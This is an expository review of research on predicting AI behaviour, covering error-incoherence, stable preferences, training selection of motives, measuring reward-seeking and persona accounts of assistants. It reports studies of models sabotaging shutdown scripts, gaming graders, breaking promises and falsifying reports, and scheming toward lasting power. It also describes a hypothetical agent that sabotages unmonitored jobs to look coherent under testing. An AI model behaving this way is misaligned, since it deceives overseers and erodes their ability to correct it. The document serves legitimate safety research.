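Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance measures how widely the results scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 if all its error comes from inconsistency.

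The main tasks had known right answers, because bias is measured as the distance from a correct answer. They included multiple-choice questions on science (the GPQA benchmark) and general knowledge (MMLU), real software faults for an agent to repair (SWE-bench), and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family in several sizes. The researchers ran each question at least 30 times. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they used ten different sets of example questions in the prompt, with three runs for each set.

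The clearest finding was that error-incoherence was higher on questions that models reasoned about for longer, and on software tasks that took more actions. Since models reason longer about hard questions, the researchers also split the runs on each question into a shorter half and a longer half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer one. This does not show that longer reasoning causes inconsistency, because a run may be long because the model had already made a mistake. When the researchers raised the setting that controls how much a model reasons, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

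The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose with size, though those results were noisy. Error-incoherence on the hardest questions also tended to rise with size in Gemma 3 models, but not in Llama 3 models. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the networks learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

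Hägele and colleagues concluded that when advanced AI fails at hard tasks, its failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a stable goal.

### What error-incoherence responds to

In the simplest case of the software measure, an agent's code passes a single test with probability p. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the target is 1 and the average result is p.

1. The agent is off by 1 when it fails and by 0 when it passes, so the average squared error is 1 − p.
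2. The squared bias is (1 − p)².
3. The variance is p(1 − p).
4. Dividing the variance by the error gives an error-incoherence of p.

For a single test, or a set of equally hard ones, error-incoherence equals the success rate. An agent that passes 90% of the time therefore scores 0.9 and one that passes 10% of the time scores 0.1, even though both have a variance of 0.09 and an observer can predict them equally well. Hägele and colleagues wrote in a blog post that their measure separates the type of error from the rate of error, but in these cases the success rate alone determines the score.

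This measure is more informative when tests differ in difficulty. Across several tests, it is the chance that a failure picked at random would have been a pass on another run. It equals the average pass rate, with each test weighted by how often the agent fails it. An agent that always passes one test and always fails another scores 0. An agent that passes each test half the time has the same overall success rate but scores 0.5.

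The success rate cannot explain why error-incoherence rose on tasks that took longer. Models generally did worse on those tasks, which by itself would have lowered error-incoherence, so the rise means that their failures really were harder to repeat.

The finding about size is more doubtful, because larger models succeed more often and one version of the measure can make a successful model look incoherent. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, examined the logarithm-based version that Hägele and colleagues used for multiple-choice questions. When each run gives a single letter and the model's most common answer is correct, almost all the error counts as variance, however rare the mistakes are. A model that gives the right answer eight times in nine scores 1.0, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times in nine scores 0.125. A model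 that spreads its answers evenly over three options scores 0.94, so it looks slightly more coherent than the model that is usually right.

A model can thus become more consistent while its error-incoherence rises. If a small model always fails five of ten software tests and passes each of the others 80% of the time, its error-incoherence is about 0.13. A larger model that passes every test 95% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.95, even though it departs from its usual result half as often.

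Graham and colleagues reanalysed the original data with four other measures, including how often two runs disagree and how often a run departs from the model's usual answer. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, so the largest models' next answers were easier to predict. Error-incoherence measures only whether a failure that has happened once is likely to happen again.

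### Consistent mistakes and wrong goals

These numbers support conclusions about AI risk only if consistent errors indicate a wrong goal and inconsistent errors indicate the lack of one, and neither assumption is safe.

A model can make the same mistake consistently without pursuing a goal. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM gives the example of a broken model that produces the same answer to every question. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, agrees that the measure would count this model as coherent. A model may also repeat a mistake because it has learned something false or lacks an ability. The smallest networks in the surface experiment had a high bias because they got stuck on the way down, not because they were moving toward a different point.

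Kenton and colleagues' method of changing what an action achieves can help here. For example, a coding agent might be making useless edits that satisfy a faulty test. If somebody repairs the test, an agent whose goal is to pass it should try something else, but one that is repeating an edit from training may keep making the same edit.

Hägele and colleagues also point out that bias can arise because training fails to make the model pursue the objective developers set, or because developers set the wrong objective. The researchers believe the objective was sound in the tasks they studied, but worry that errors from wrong objectives would dominate in tasks where the objective was not sound. Their results therefore provide little evidence about a model that training has rewarded for the wrong thing.

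Varied actions can serve a goal. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, and a commenter on RobertM's essay objected that the measure would treat such play as noise. The objection applies less to software tasks, where the researchers scored outcomes. Two runs that repair a program with different code but pass the same tests add nothing to the variance.

A harder problem arises when an agent's behaviour depends on something the observer does not track. Suppose an agent sabotages every job in which it sees no sign of monitoring, which is 10% of its jobs. An observer who pools all the jobs will find a 90% success rate and an error-incoherence of 0.9. An observer who separates the jobs in which the agent saw signs of monitoring from the rest will find that it never fails in the first group and always fails in the second, which gives an error-incoherence of 0. RobertM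 argues that a deceptive agent could look incoherent but friendly during testing. Sohl-Dickstein replies that such an agent consistently brings about an outcome nobody wants, so its errors count as bias. That is true of the sabotaged jobs, but the observer has to know which jobs to group together. In the multiple-choice experiments, any regular response to the example questions in the prompt would have counted as variance.

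A model could also adopt one goal at the start of each run and keep it until the end, perhaps because training had left it with a mixture of motives. Its behaviour would vary between runs, but an observer could infer the goal from the first few steps of a run and predict the rest. One of the paper's authors, commenting on RobertM's essay, acknowledged that they had not studied consistency within a run, which is a separate property, and that "coherence" had been a confusing name for the property they did study.

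Graham and colleagues add two ordinary reasons for varied answers: a question may be ambiguous, or the model may be indifferent. In one experiment they describe, models sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished a task. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda found that the sabotage, which looked like self-preservation, largely disappeared when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the task.

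### Evidence for stable preferences

The best-known evidence that models do have stable goals comes from making them choose between outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of about 500, which included gaining money, saving lives and giving an AI more computing power. For each model, they then looked for a set of utilities that would account for its choices. Their statistical model gives each outcome an average utility μ and an amount of noise σ, and predicts that

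P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If A's average utility is 1 higher than B's and both have a σ of 1, the model should choose A about 76% of the time. Choices can therefore vary from run to run and still fit a single utility function.

The fit improved as models grew, and models from different families came to have similar utilities. The preferences also held under translation into seven languages and changes of wording. Developers had presumably not intended some of them, such as valuing people of certain nationalities above others. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found similar regularity in seven newer models. Utilities fitted to some of a model's choices predicted 94.4% of its other choices, on average.

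Several results limit what an observer can conclude from this. For example, a forced choice hides indifference. Graham and colleagues report that GPT-4o chose a neutral option every time when Ariba Khan and colleagues added one to comparisons of this kind.

A model's preferences may also have no effect on how it works. Zhou and Ackerman asked models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who did not know about the prizes preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is close to chance. The models could do better, since judges preferred entries written under instructions to try hard 76.8% of the time. A conscientious worker might do equally good work for any prize, so this does not prove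 that the preferences are unreal, but an observer could not have used them to predict effort.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences carry over to new versions of the same outcome. They turned 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes into ladders of seven versions, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and 30 other outcomes. Against the same alternative, a model with coherent values should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. Across 16 model configurations, this held for the whole ladder in only 59.5% of pairings between a ladder and another outcome. The models could recognise the order, since they picked the better of two versions from the same ladder 97% of the time.

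A single changed choice out of 20 can be enough to fail this test, but a model passes if it always rejects the ladder's outcome, however good that outcome becomes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80%, but its choices changed notably little from one end of the ladder to the other, so some of its apparent consistency may have been a failure to respond to changes in the outcome. For most ladders, a version's position helped predict choices that the researchers had held out, so the general direction of a preference was more reliable than its details.

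A model's trade-offs can also depend on context. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between outcomes either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. Each model made 122,500 choices among 50 outcomes. The overall rankings were very similar in all five contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the trade-offs differed. For a typical pair of outcomes, the ratio between their utilities was about 2.5 times as large in one context as in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, for two when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts. Because these differences were systematic, repeating the question in a single context would not have revealed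 them.

### Whether more capable models are more consistent

RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein disagree about the original results on model size. RobertM thinks that in most of the experiments, coherence stayed the same or increased as models grew. Sohl-Dickstein says that more intelligent systems had more incoherent errors in two of three settings. One was the surface experiment, in which the largest network had only about 5 million parameters. The other was a survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by how well a single goal explained their behaviour. The survey measures opinion, and its result may partly reflect that capable systems do more kinds of things. A commenter on RobertM's essay observed that Google is more capable than when it had ten employees, but arguably less coherent. The third setting, which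 used full-sized language models, gave the mixed result.

Critics also argue that companies are trying to build agents that can complete long projects, and that such agents must stick to a plan. Sohl-Dickstein replies that this pressure reduces total error but doesn't determine whether the remaining errors will be consistent.

Later tests do not settle whether more capable models have more consistent preferences. Ajayi and colleagues found that, without reasoning, the smallest GPT-5.4 model kept the order of the ladder 25% of the time, the middle one 54% and the largest 41%. Reasoning raised these scores to 58%, 74% and 59%, so it helped more reliably than size did. In Trhlik and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and the small Llama 3.1 8B was the least. More capable models may answer more consistently in a fixed setting but change their answers more when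 the setting changes, though five models are too few to establish this.

Hägele and colleagues and Mazeika and colleagues tested models that are now old. Graham and colleagues, writing in October 2026, included newer ones such as Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5. They wrote 175 short questions that left little room for ambiguity or indifference, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. Each model answered every question 20 times, and another model sorted the answers into groups, placing two answers in different groups if no single agent could sincerely hold both. If a fraction p_k of the answers falls into group k, the spread is H = −Σ p_k ln p_k, and e^H is the effective number of positions. If 19 answers fall into one group and one into another, the effective number is 1.22.

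The 16 standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 positions per question. Depending on the model, all 20 answers took the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions. A version of GPT-4.1 further trained on insecure code averaged about 2.4 positions. When asked to describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities, whereas the original GPT-4.1 took the same position every time. Researchers often use such retrained models to study what an AI with bad goals would do, but no single goal or character would predict this model's next answer.

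The questions favour the standard models, because developers train them to give settled answers on many of these subjects. The questions are also short, and the models answered with little or no reasoning, so they could still fail inconsistently on long tasks. Twenty answers can also miss rare behaviour. If a model does something in 1% of its answers, there is about an 82% chance that it won't appear in 20 attempts.

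### Predicting a model that is consistent only in some domains

The same model can be much more consistent on some topics than on others. In Ajayi and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 with reasoning kept the order of the ladder 90% of the time for outcomes about life and species, but 10% for outcomes about religion. An observer should therefore estimate a model's consistency separately for each topic.

Suppose a model choosing between two options follows a certain goal 99% of the time on medical questions and 60% of the time on religious ones. An observer who pools equal numbers of both will predict that it follows the goal 79.5% of the time. A forecast's score is the average natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the model did, and higher is better. On medical questions, the pooled forecast scores −0.24, while a forecast of 99% would score −0.06. On religious questions, it scores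 −0.77, which is worse than the −0.69 for a 50–50 guess. A goal that predicts well in one domain can therefore make predictions worse in another, and the observer would do better to forecast 60% on religious questions. Before relying on a goal to predict answers on an untested subject, the observer should gather answers in several contexts.

On long tasks, an observer should expect failures to vary and should not infer a wrong goal from a single bad run. Averaging several answers makes the result more predictable. Hägele and colleagues found with o4-mini that doubling the number of answers averaged roughly halved the variance. Averaging is little help when an agent has already deleted a file, because that action can't be averaged with those from other runs.

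If an agent fails at the same job in the same way ten times, an observer can predict the eleventh failure without knowing the cause. But to predict what the agent will do on a different job, the observer has to find out whether it lacked an ability, misread its instructions or was trying to do something else.

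## Predicting from training: rewarded motives and learned characters

When an agent's behaviour fits several goals, an observer can look for more evidence in its training. One approach is to ask which motives the training would have rewarded, and another is to ask which character the model learned to play. In both, the observer takes the design stance toward the training process, then predicts what the finished agent will do from its motives or personality, much as in the intentional stance.

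### Which motives training rewards

The *behavioral selection model*, an informal theory published online in December 2025, treats training as selecting some parts of an AI over others. Its basic unit is the *cognitive pattern*, a computation inside the AI that influences its actions. For example, one pattern in a cleaning robot might make the arm reach for any rubbish in the centre of the camera's view. If picking up rubbish earns reward, reinforcement learning strengthens this pattern. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, recommends this vocabulary to alignment researchers because it follows how training changes a model.

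In this theory, a *motivation* is a pattern of favouring actions that are predicted to bring about a certain outcome. The term describes how an AI's actions depend on its situation, and does not imply that anything inside the AI resembles a human motive. A motivation can be as small as aiming to close every bracket in a program, so an observer could describe any behaviour as the product of enough motivations. The theory can predict behaviour only because it also accounts for how training would affect each motivation.

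Suppose a coding agent's reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a *reward model*, a second network that rates the program. To predict which motivations training will favour, an observer goes through these steps:

1. Draw a causal graph of what the agent's actions can affect. Here the actions affect the test results and the reward model's score, which together determine the reward. The reward determines how much influence the patterns behind those actions will have once the developers deploy the agent, and that influence affects what happens in the world afterwards.
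2. Choose a possible motivation and find its aim on the graph.
3. Work out what an agent with that aim would do in training, given what it knows and how capable it is.
4. Follow the arrows from those actions to influence in deployment. The more the actions increase it, the more strongly training selects for the motivation.

The third step matters because the same aim can lead to different actions. An agent might want a high number in the log file where the developers record its reward. If passing the tests is the best way to get one, training will strengthen this aim. If the agent learns to edit the log file without changing the reward used in training, it will get the number it wants, but training will no longer favour the aim.

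Three kinds of motivation can earn the highest possible reward. *Fitness-seekers* want to be selected, or want something that leads directly to selection. They include reward-seekers, which want a high score, and influence-seekers, which want to keep their influence over the AI's behaviour. *Schemers* seek reward because it leads to influence in deployment, which would help them get something else they want, such as lasting power. The third kind, called a *kludge* in the theory, is a bundle of narrower habits. These might include satisfying any test in sight and writing comments that the reward model scores highly.

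The motive the developers intended may score lower than all of these. Suppose a repair job has ten tests, one of which wrongly fails sound repairs. An agent that wants only to make sound repairs scores 9, while a reward-seeker, a schemer or an agent with a suitable bundle of habits scores 10.

### Why good behaviour in training fits several motives

A simplified calculation shows what training can and cannot change. Suppose that each motive starts with a share w of the influence over an agent's behaviour, and that training multiplies this share by an amount that depends only on the reward r that the motive earns:

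new share ∝ w × e^(s × r),

where s stands for the total amount of training. Let the intended motive start with 97% of the influence, reward-seeking with 2% and scheming with 1%. If s is 5, one extra point of reward multiplies a motive's share by about 148 relative to the others. The intended motive falls to 18%, reward-seeking rises to 55% and scheming to 27%.

Reward-seeking is still exactly twice as common as scheming, and more training of this kind would not change that ratio. When two motives produce the same behaviour, the reward cannot favour either, so watching the training does not help an observer tell which is present. To tell them apart, the observer needs to know how common each was at the start or find a situation where they would lead to different actions.

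The theory suggests several such situations, including an *honest test*, in which developers credibly offer the AI a high reward for doing something harmful or useless.

| Motive | Ordinary training | Honest test | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Does whatever scores best | Takes the reward, even if developers will then try to remove the trait | Probably acts as if it might still be in training |
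| Influence-seeking | Does whatever scores best | Refuses, to avoid discovery | Tries to remain in use |
| Scheming | Does whatever scores best | Probably refuses, to avoid discovery | Tries to gain lasting power |
| Bundle of habits | Does whatever scores best | May take the reward, if one of the habits applies | Depends on the habits, and may look much like training |

Selecting models with tests like this can also raise the odds of scheming. Suppose a model is initially twice as likely to be a reward-seeker as a schemer, and developers discard every model that fails an honest test. If the test catches nine reward-seekers in ten but only one schemer in ten, a model that passes is 4.5 times as likely to be a schemer as a reward-seeker. Developers who respond to a failed test by training on similar tests may only teach the model to behave well when it recognises a test.

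It is harder to establish how common each motive is at the start. A single general motive may take less of a network to store than a long list of habits. Habits are quicker to apply, though, and a schemer has to do extra reasoning to connect its distant aim with the present task. One critic objected that slow reasoning should count against a motive only if it lowers the reward, in which case it belongs with the selection pressures. Another argument is that scheming is likely because many different long-term aims would lead to it. A second critic replied that counting possible aims proves nothing without an account of which ones neural networks tend to learn. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says there is no particular reason to expect reward-seeking over other fitness-seeking motives, and that it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

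The theory's proponents also acknowledge that it leaves out some important influences. The order of events in training can matter, because an AI penalised early for a crude trick may never try the subtle version that would have worked. An AI that reflects on its aims may change them, and agents that share a memory may pass ideas to one another after training has ended. One proponent later suggested in a post that reflection might turn out to be the main source of AI motives.

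### Measuring what training selects

Several groups have begun to replace the causal graph with equations from evolutionary biology. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which relates the spread of a trait to its correlation with success. If copies keep the traits of the originals, then

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / average of w,

where w is the success of each attempt, z says whether the attempt has the trait, and Cov is their covariance. Suppose a model solves half its problems, and its reasoning mentions a grader in 40% of the successful attempts and 20% of the failed ones. The covariance is 0.05 and the average success is 0.5, so a round of training that copies only successful attempts will raise the trait from 30% to 40%. This happens even though the reward has nothing to do with mentioning graders.

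The study first tests the equation on a small artificial policy in which reward depends only on the quality of an action. Traits that correlate positively with quality spread and those that correlate negatively decline, and the equation closely matches both changes. A trait that none of the actions has cannot spread, however useful it would be.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes predictions of this kind for a language model before reinforcement learning begins. It uses a *replicator equation*, in which a behaviour spreads according to how common it already is and how far its reward exceeds the average. For the average reward R, this gives

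dR/dt = κη × σ_R,

where σ_R is the standard deviation of the rewards for a group of attempts at the same problem, and κη is a constant of the training recipe. If attempts either pass or fail and half of them pass, σ_R is 0.5. If 1% pass it is about 0.1, and if none do it is zero and learning stops. The researchers fitted the constant on a single run and then predicted how much each component of the reward would improve across 318 runs. The correlation with the actual improvements was 0.79. The report also found that the prevalence of a behaviour before reinforcement learning was informative by itself but could change dramatically during it.

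Chance matters most when the rewarded behaviour is rare. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on a puzzle in which a familiar rule stops working. When the right action was rare, each run either learned to use it everywhere or never learned it. The best predictor of which would happen was the expected number of groups of attempts in which the action would win. With about 35 such groups, a run had even odds of learning the action. If a model tries a winning action once in 1,000 attempts and each group is 16 attempts at one problem, about 1.6% of groups will contain the action, so even odds require about 2,200 groups. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* also emphasises the starting point and describes a rich-get-richer effect. An observer who knows only the reward may therefore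 predict behaviour that the model never learns.

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a way to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common and to settle arguments that have so far been qualitative.

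*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, led to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. To illustrate the reasoning with invented numbers, suppose a habit that works in one environment starts out 1,000 times as strong as reward-seeking, and each useful update strengthens a pattern by 10%. After 100 updates in that environment, both patterns have grown about 13,800-fold, so the habit is still 1,000 times as strong as reward-seeking. If the same 100 updates are spread evenly over ten environments, each with its own equally strong habit, each habit gets only ten updates and grows 2.6-fold. Reward-seeking gets all 100 and ends up about five times as strong as any of the habits. In the toy model, reward-seeking can overtake the habits from a very low starting point if the training is varied enough.

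This argument holds only if learning to seek reward in one environment carries over to the next. A comment on *Physics of RL* points out this condition and adds that motives may differ in *learnability*. An agent that reasons explicitly about its reward may do badly at first but discover better strategies sooner, which would help reward-seeking spread.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

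Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a good grader rewards what users and developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separates what graders reward from what users and developers want by giving models false beliefs about the graders. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This definition excludes models that have only learned habits that score well.

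The researchers could have put the grader's preferences in the prompt, but a capable model might not believe them or might realise that it was in a test. They found GPT-5.5, for example, treating such a prompt as a test and choosing the users' side. They therefore trained the beliefs into the model:

1. They described an imaginary world in which the grader and another authority want opposite things. For example, the grader gives higher marks for *list comprehensions*, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops.
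2. A language model expanded the description of each authority's preference into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. The documents said what the authorities preferred, but not how AI models responded, so that the model under test could not simply imitate them.
3. The researchers trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on a set with the two preferences swapped.
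4. They gave both copies programming tasks and compared how often each copy used comprehensions.

Putting two authorities in conflict solves a problem from early trials. A model that learns only that graders like comprehensions may infer that users like them too, and use them for the users' sake. In one trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and started using them.

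The measure is a difference in log-odds, ln(r₁/(1 − r₁)) − ln(r₂/(1 − r₂)), where r₁ is how often a model takes an action when it believes the grader wants it and the other authority does not, and r₂ is how often it takes that action when it believes the other authority wants it and the grader does not.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in most cases. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four sets of tasks, although training had moved it closer to users. The researchers attribute the remaining lean to weak training and the original model's preference for graders.

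They then tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They made 36 retrained copies of each checkpoint, covering three features of programming style and every pairing of grader, users, leadership and European law. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader on average, while the balance between the other authorities changed much less. That difference makes it less likely that later checkpoints were just better at learning from the documents. The shift toward the grader was clear on simple Python problems but uneven on more realistic programming exercises.

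Another experiment used honesty instead of programming style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the job. An early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and leadership wanted honesty, and 24% of the time when it had learned the opposite. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. The change in belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and about 68 in the late one. The gap was also much larger for the late checkpoint in a task that tempted the model to falsify reports.

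In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treated broken commitments as failures. It considered whether admitting that it could not finish would satisfy the grader, and decided the grader probably just ran the tests. It then made the promise and broke it. The researchers picked out this transcript, so it does not show how often the model reasoned this way.

Models that outside researchers had trained to cheat on tests also became more sensitive to the grader. When Højmark and colleagues reversed the grader's preference, the use of comprehensions changed by 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and by 86 in the version trained to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, it changed by 2 points before the training and 15 after. The same kind of training can evidently affect different models to very different degrees.

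The experiment helps separate some motives that ordinary training cannot. When the model's beliefs about the grader change, a narrow habit should persist, while reward-seeking behavior should change to match the new beliefs. But a schemer that expects oversight would also follow the grader, and the researchers' definition of reward-seeking deliberately includes it. Most of their tests involved coding, and they say a model may seek reward in some settings but not others.

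In the blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on one model, but it suggests that the o3 result may not hold for every model trained this way.

### The character a model plays

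The other description starts with pretraining. To predict what comes next in novels, speeches and online arguments, a language model has to learn how many kinds of people think and talk. In 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus proposed calling such a model a *simulator* and the characters it produces *simulacra*. A simulator can produce a character who wants revenge without itself wanting revenge. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots as playing roles, and illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A person chooses an object before the questions start, but a chatbot may choose one only when asked to reveal it, by generating something that fits its earlier answers. If the user regenerates the final answer, the object may be different.

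In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop these ideas into an account of AI assistants. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. On their account, users mostly interact with this character, so an observer should be able to predict what an AI assistant will do from the Assistant's beliefs, values and personality. They think it is reasonable to attribute human traits to the Assistant, even if it is doubtful whether the network that produces it should be described in the same way.

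The account also predicts how training will generalise. For each training example, an observer asks what character would give that answer to that prompt, and expects the Assistant to become more like that character. In an idealised version, the model updates its probabilities for the Assistant's character by Bayes' rule. Suppose it initially assigns a 99% probability to the Assistant being honest and 1% to it being malicious. Suppose also that an honest programmer would insert a security flaw without warning the user 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. After one example of such a flaw, the probability of malice is 34%, and after two it is 96%. If the user had asked for the flaw, both characters would probably have supplied it, so the example would hardly change the probabilities.

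Real models show a similar contrast. When Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, the models also began to express wishes to harm people or take over the world. This effect, called *emergent misalignment*, largely disappears if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, a technique known as *inoculation prompting*. In another experiment, models trained to use archaic names for birds also said that the United States had 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth century.

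Statements about the Assistant can have the same effect as examples. One group trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so. Another group found that adding more descriptions of well-behaved AI to the pretraining text made the assistant behave better, and that descriptions of badly behaved AI had the opposite effect.

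Marks and colleagues find further support inside the models. In GPT-4o, researchers identified a pattern of activity that becomes stronger after training on bad examples and controls much of the resulting misbehaviour. The same pattern is active when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters. Christina Lu and others found what they call the *Assistant Axis*, a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to how much it is behaving like an AI assistant. The Assistant lies near one end, close to helpful professionals. When the researchers pushed a model's activity away from that end, it seemed to stop identifying as an AI, and emotional conversations could cause a similar drift. The axis already exists in models that have only been pretrained, which suggests that later training placed the Assistant among characters the model had already learned.

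Features left over from pretraining are easier to study than anything new that later training adds. Marks and colleagues warn that this may make the evidence from inside the models look more favourable to their account than it is.

### Whether the character is the whole story

AI assistants also do things no ordinary character would. A model with advanced mathematical skills may say that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered that it does not, then apologised and corrected itself. Certain strings of near-nonsense can make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse.

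Marks and colleagues explain these cases as failures of the simulation. A novelist who does not know the boiling point of water cannot write a chemist who does, and a drunk novelist may write any character badly. This is plausible, but if human-like behaviour counts as evidence for a persona and strange behaviour counts as a bug, few observations could count against the account. Observers therefore need to say in advance what the character would do, as with any goal attribution, and also what the network is capable of.

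Their own main doubt is whether something other than the Assistant might also pursue goals. They compare several possibilities:

- On the *operating system* view, the network is a neutral engine that runs the simulation, and any goals belong to the characters.
- On the *shoggoth* view, named after a fictional monster, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only while that is useful.
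- On the *router* view, the network has a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. If training rewarded keeping users engaged, it might switch to whichever character held a user's attention, even if none of the characters had that aim.

A model might also be writing a story in which a helpful assistant later starts behaving badly. Someone who fully understood the Assistant character would not predict this, because the character would have no plan to change.

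In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user message saying that a coin toss would decide between an easy probability question and a request for help poisoning a city's water. The message stopped just before the result. The model continued it with the result that led to the probability question 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the model fresh from pretraining usually gave the two results about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had apparently affected text that was supposed to be the user's, which is difficult to explain if the network is a neutral engine. But when the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem without the usual chat format, it continued the request as if it were part of a computer file. That gives little support to the idea of a hidden agent that pursues its goals everywhere.

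More reinforcement learning could make the persona account less predictive. Networks that started with random weights have learned to play superhuman chess and Go without any human examples, so goal-directed behaviour can develop without a persona. Marks and colleagues expect that much larger amounts of such training would give such behaviour more opportunity to develop in language models. They had not noticed the persona account becoming less predictive during 2025, when this training grew substantially, but they had not measured this.

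Other results suggest that training need not lead to one particular character. The retrained GPT-4.1 that Graham and colleagues tested gave five incompatible identities, perhaps because training on insecure code had made several personas more likely at once. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, letting it choose its own rewards. One run produced a model that professed love for the universe, another a model that professed party loyalty, and another a model that wrote strings of hyphenated words. Zhong calls this a toy project, but it shows that the starting personas and the prompts may not determine which character emerges, or whether a recognisable one does.

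### Where the two descriptions disagree

Some behaviour makes sense for a character but would not have earned any reward. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about dangerous AI. Gemini models have expressed extreme distress over difficult programming tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro played a Pokémon game worse when it showed signs of panic. The persona account explains these behaviours more naturally than selection does, because they resemble things in the training text and some would probably have lowered the score.

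Inoculation prompting also favours the persona account over a simple version of selection. Training reinforces nearly the same answers whether or not the prompt asks for insecure code, yet the resulting models behave very differently on other tasks. A more careful selection account can accommodate this, because when the prompt asks for insecure code, a motive to follow instructions is enough to produce it, so training need not favour malice. But an observer still needs some idea of which motives a model is likely to have before they can predict which one training will strengthen.

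*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* combines these descriptions. It treats motivations as the high-level features a model uses to simulate personas, and proposes that reinforcement learning strengthens these features along with the answers they produce. Pretraining would supply the candidate motives, and which ones spread would depend on how common they are and how much reward they receive. This would explain why models can end up with motives that suit only some settings. For example, Anthropic researchers produced a model that cheated on programming tasks but behaved well in conversation, which a single consistent character would not do.

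The two descriptions' predictions differ most when a model learns that its grader rewards something its users or developers don't want. An honest assistant should keep a promise whatever the grader rewards, while a reward-seeker should keep it only if honesty scores well. The late o3 checkpoint behaved much more like a reward-seeker, and the early one was less sensitive to the grader. Explaining the late checkpoint's behavior as another character, such as a student who writes whatever the examiner likes, means choosing the character after seeing the result, whereas Højmark and colleagues had predicted that the gap would grow with training. However, their checkpoints had no safety training, and a more thoroughly trained persona might have been less influenced by the grader.

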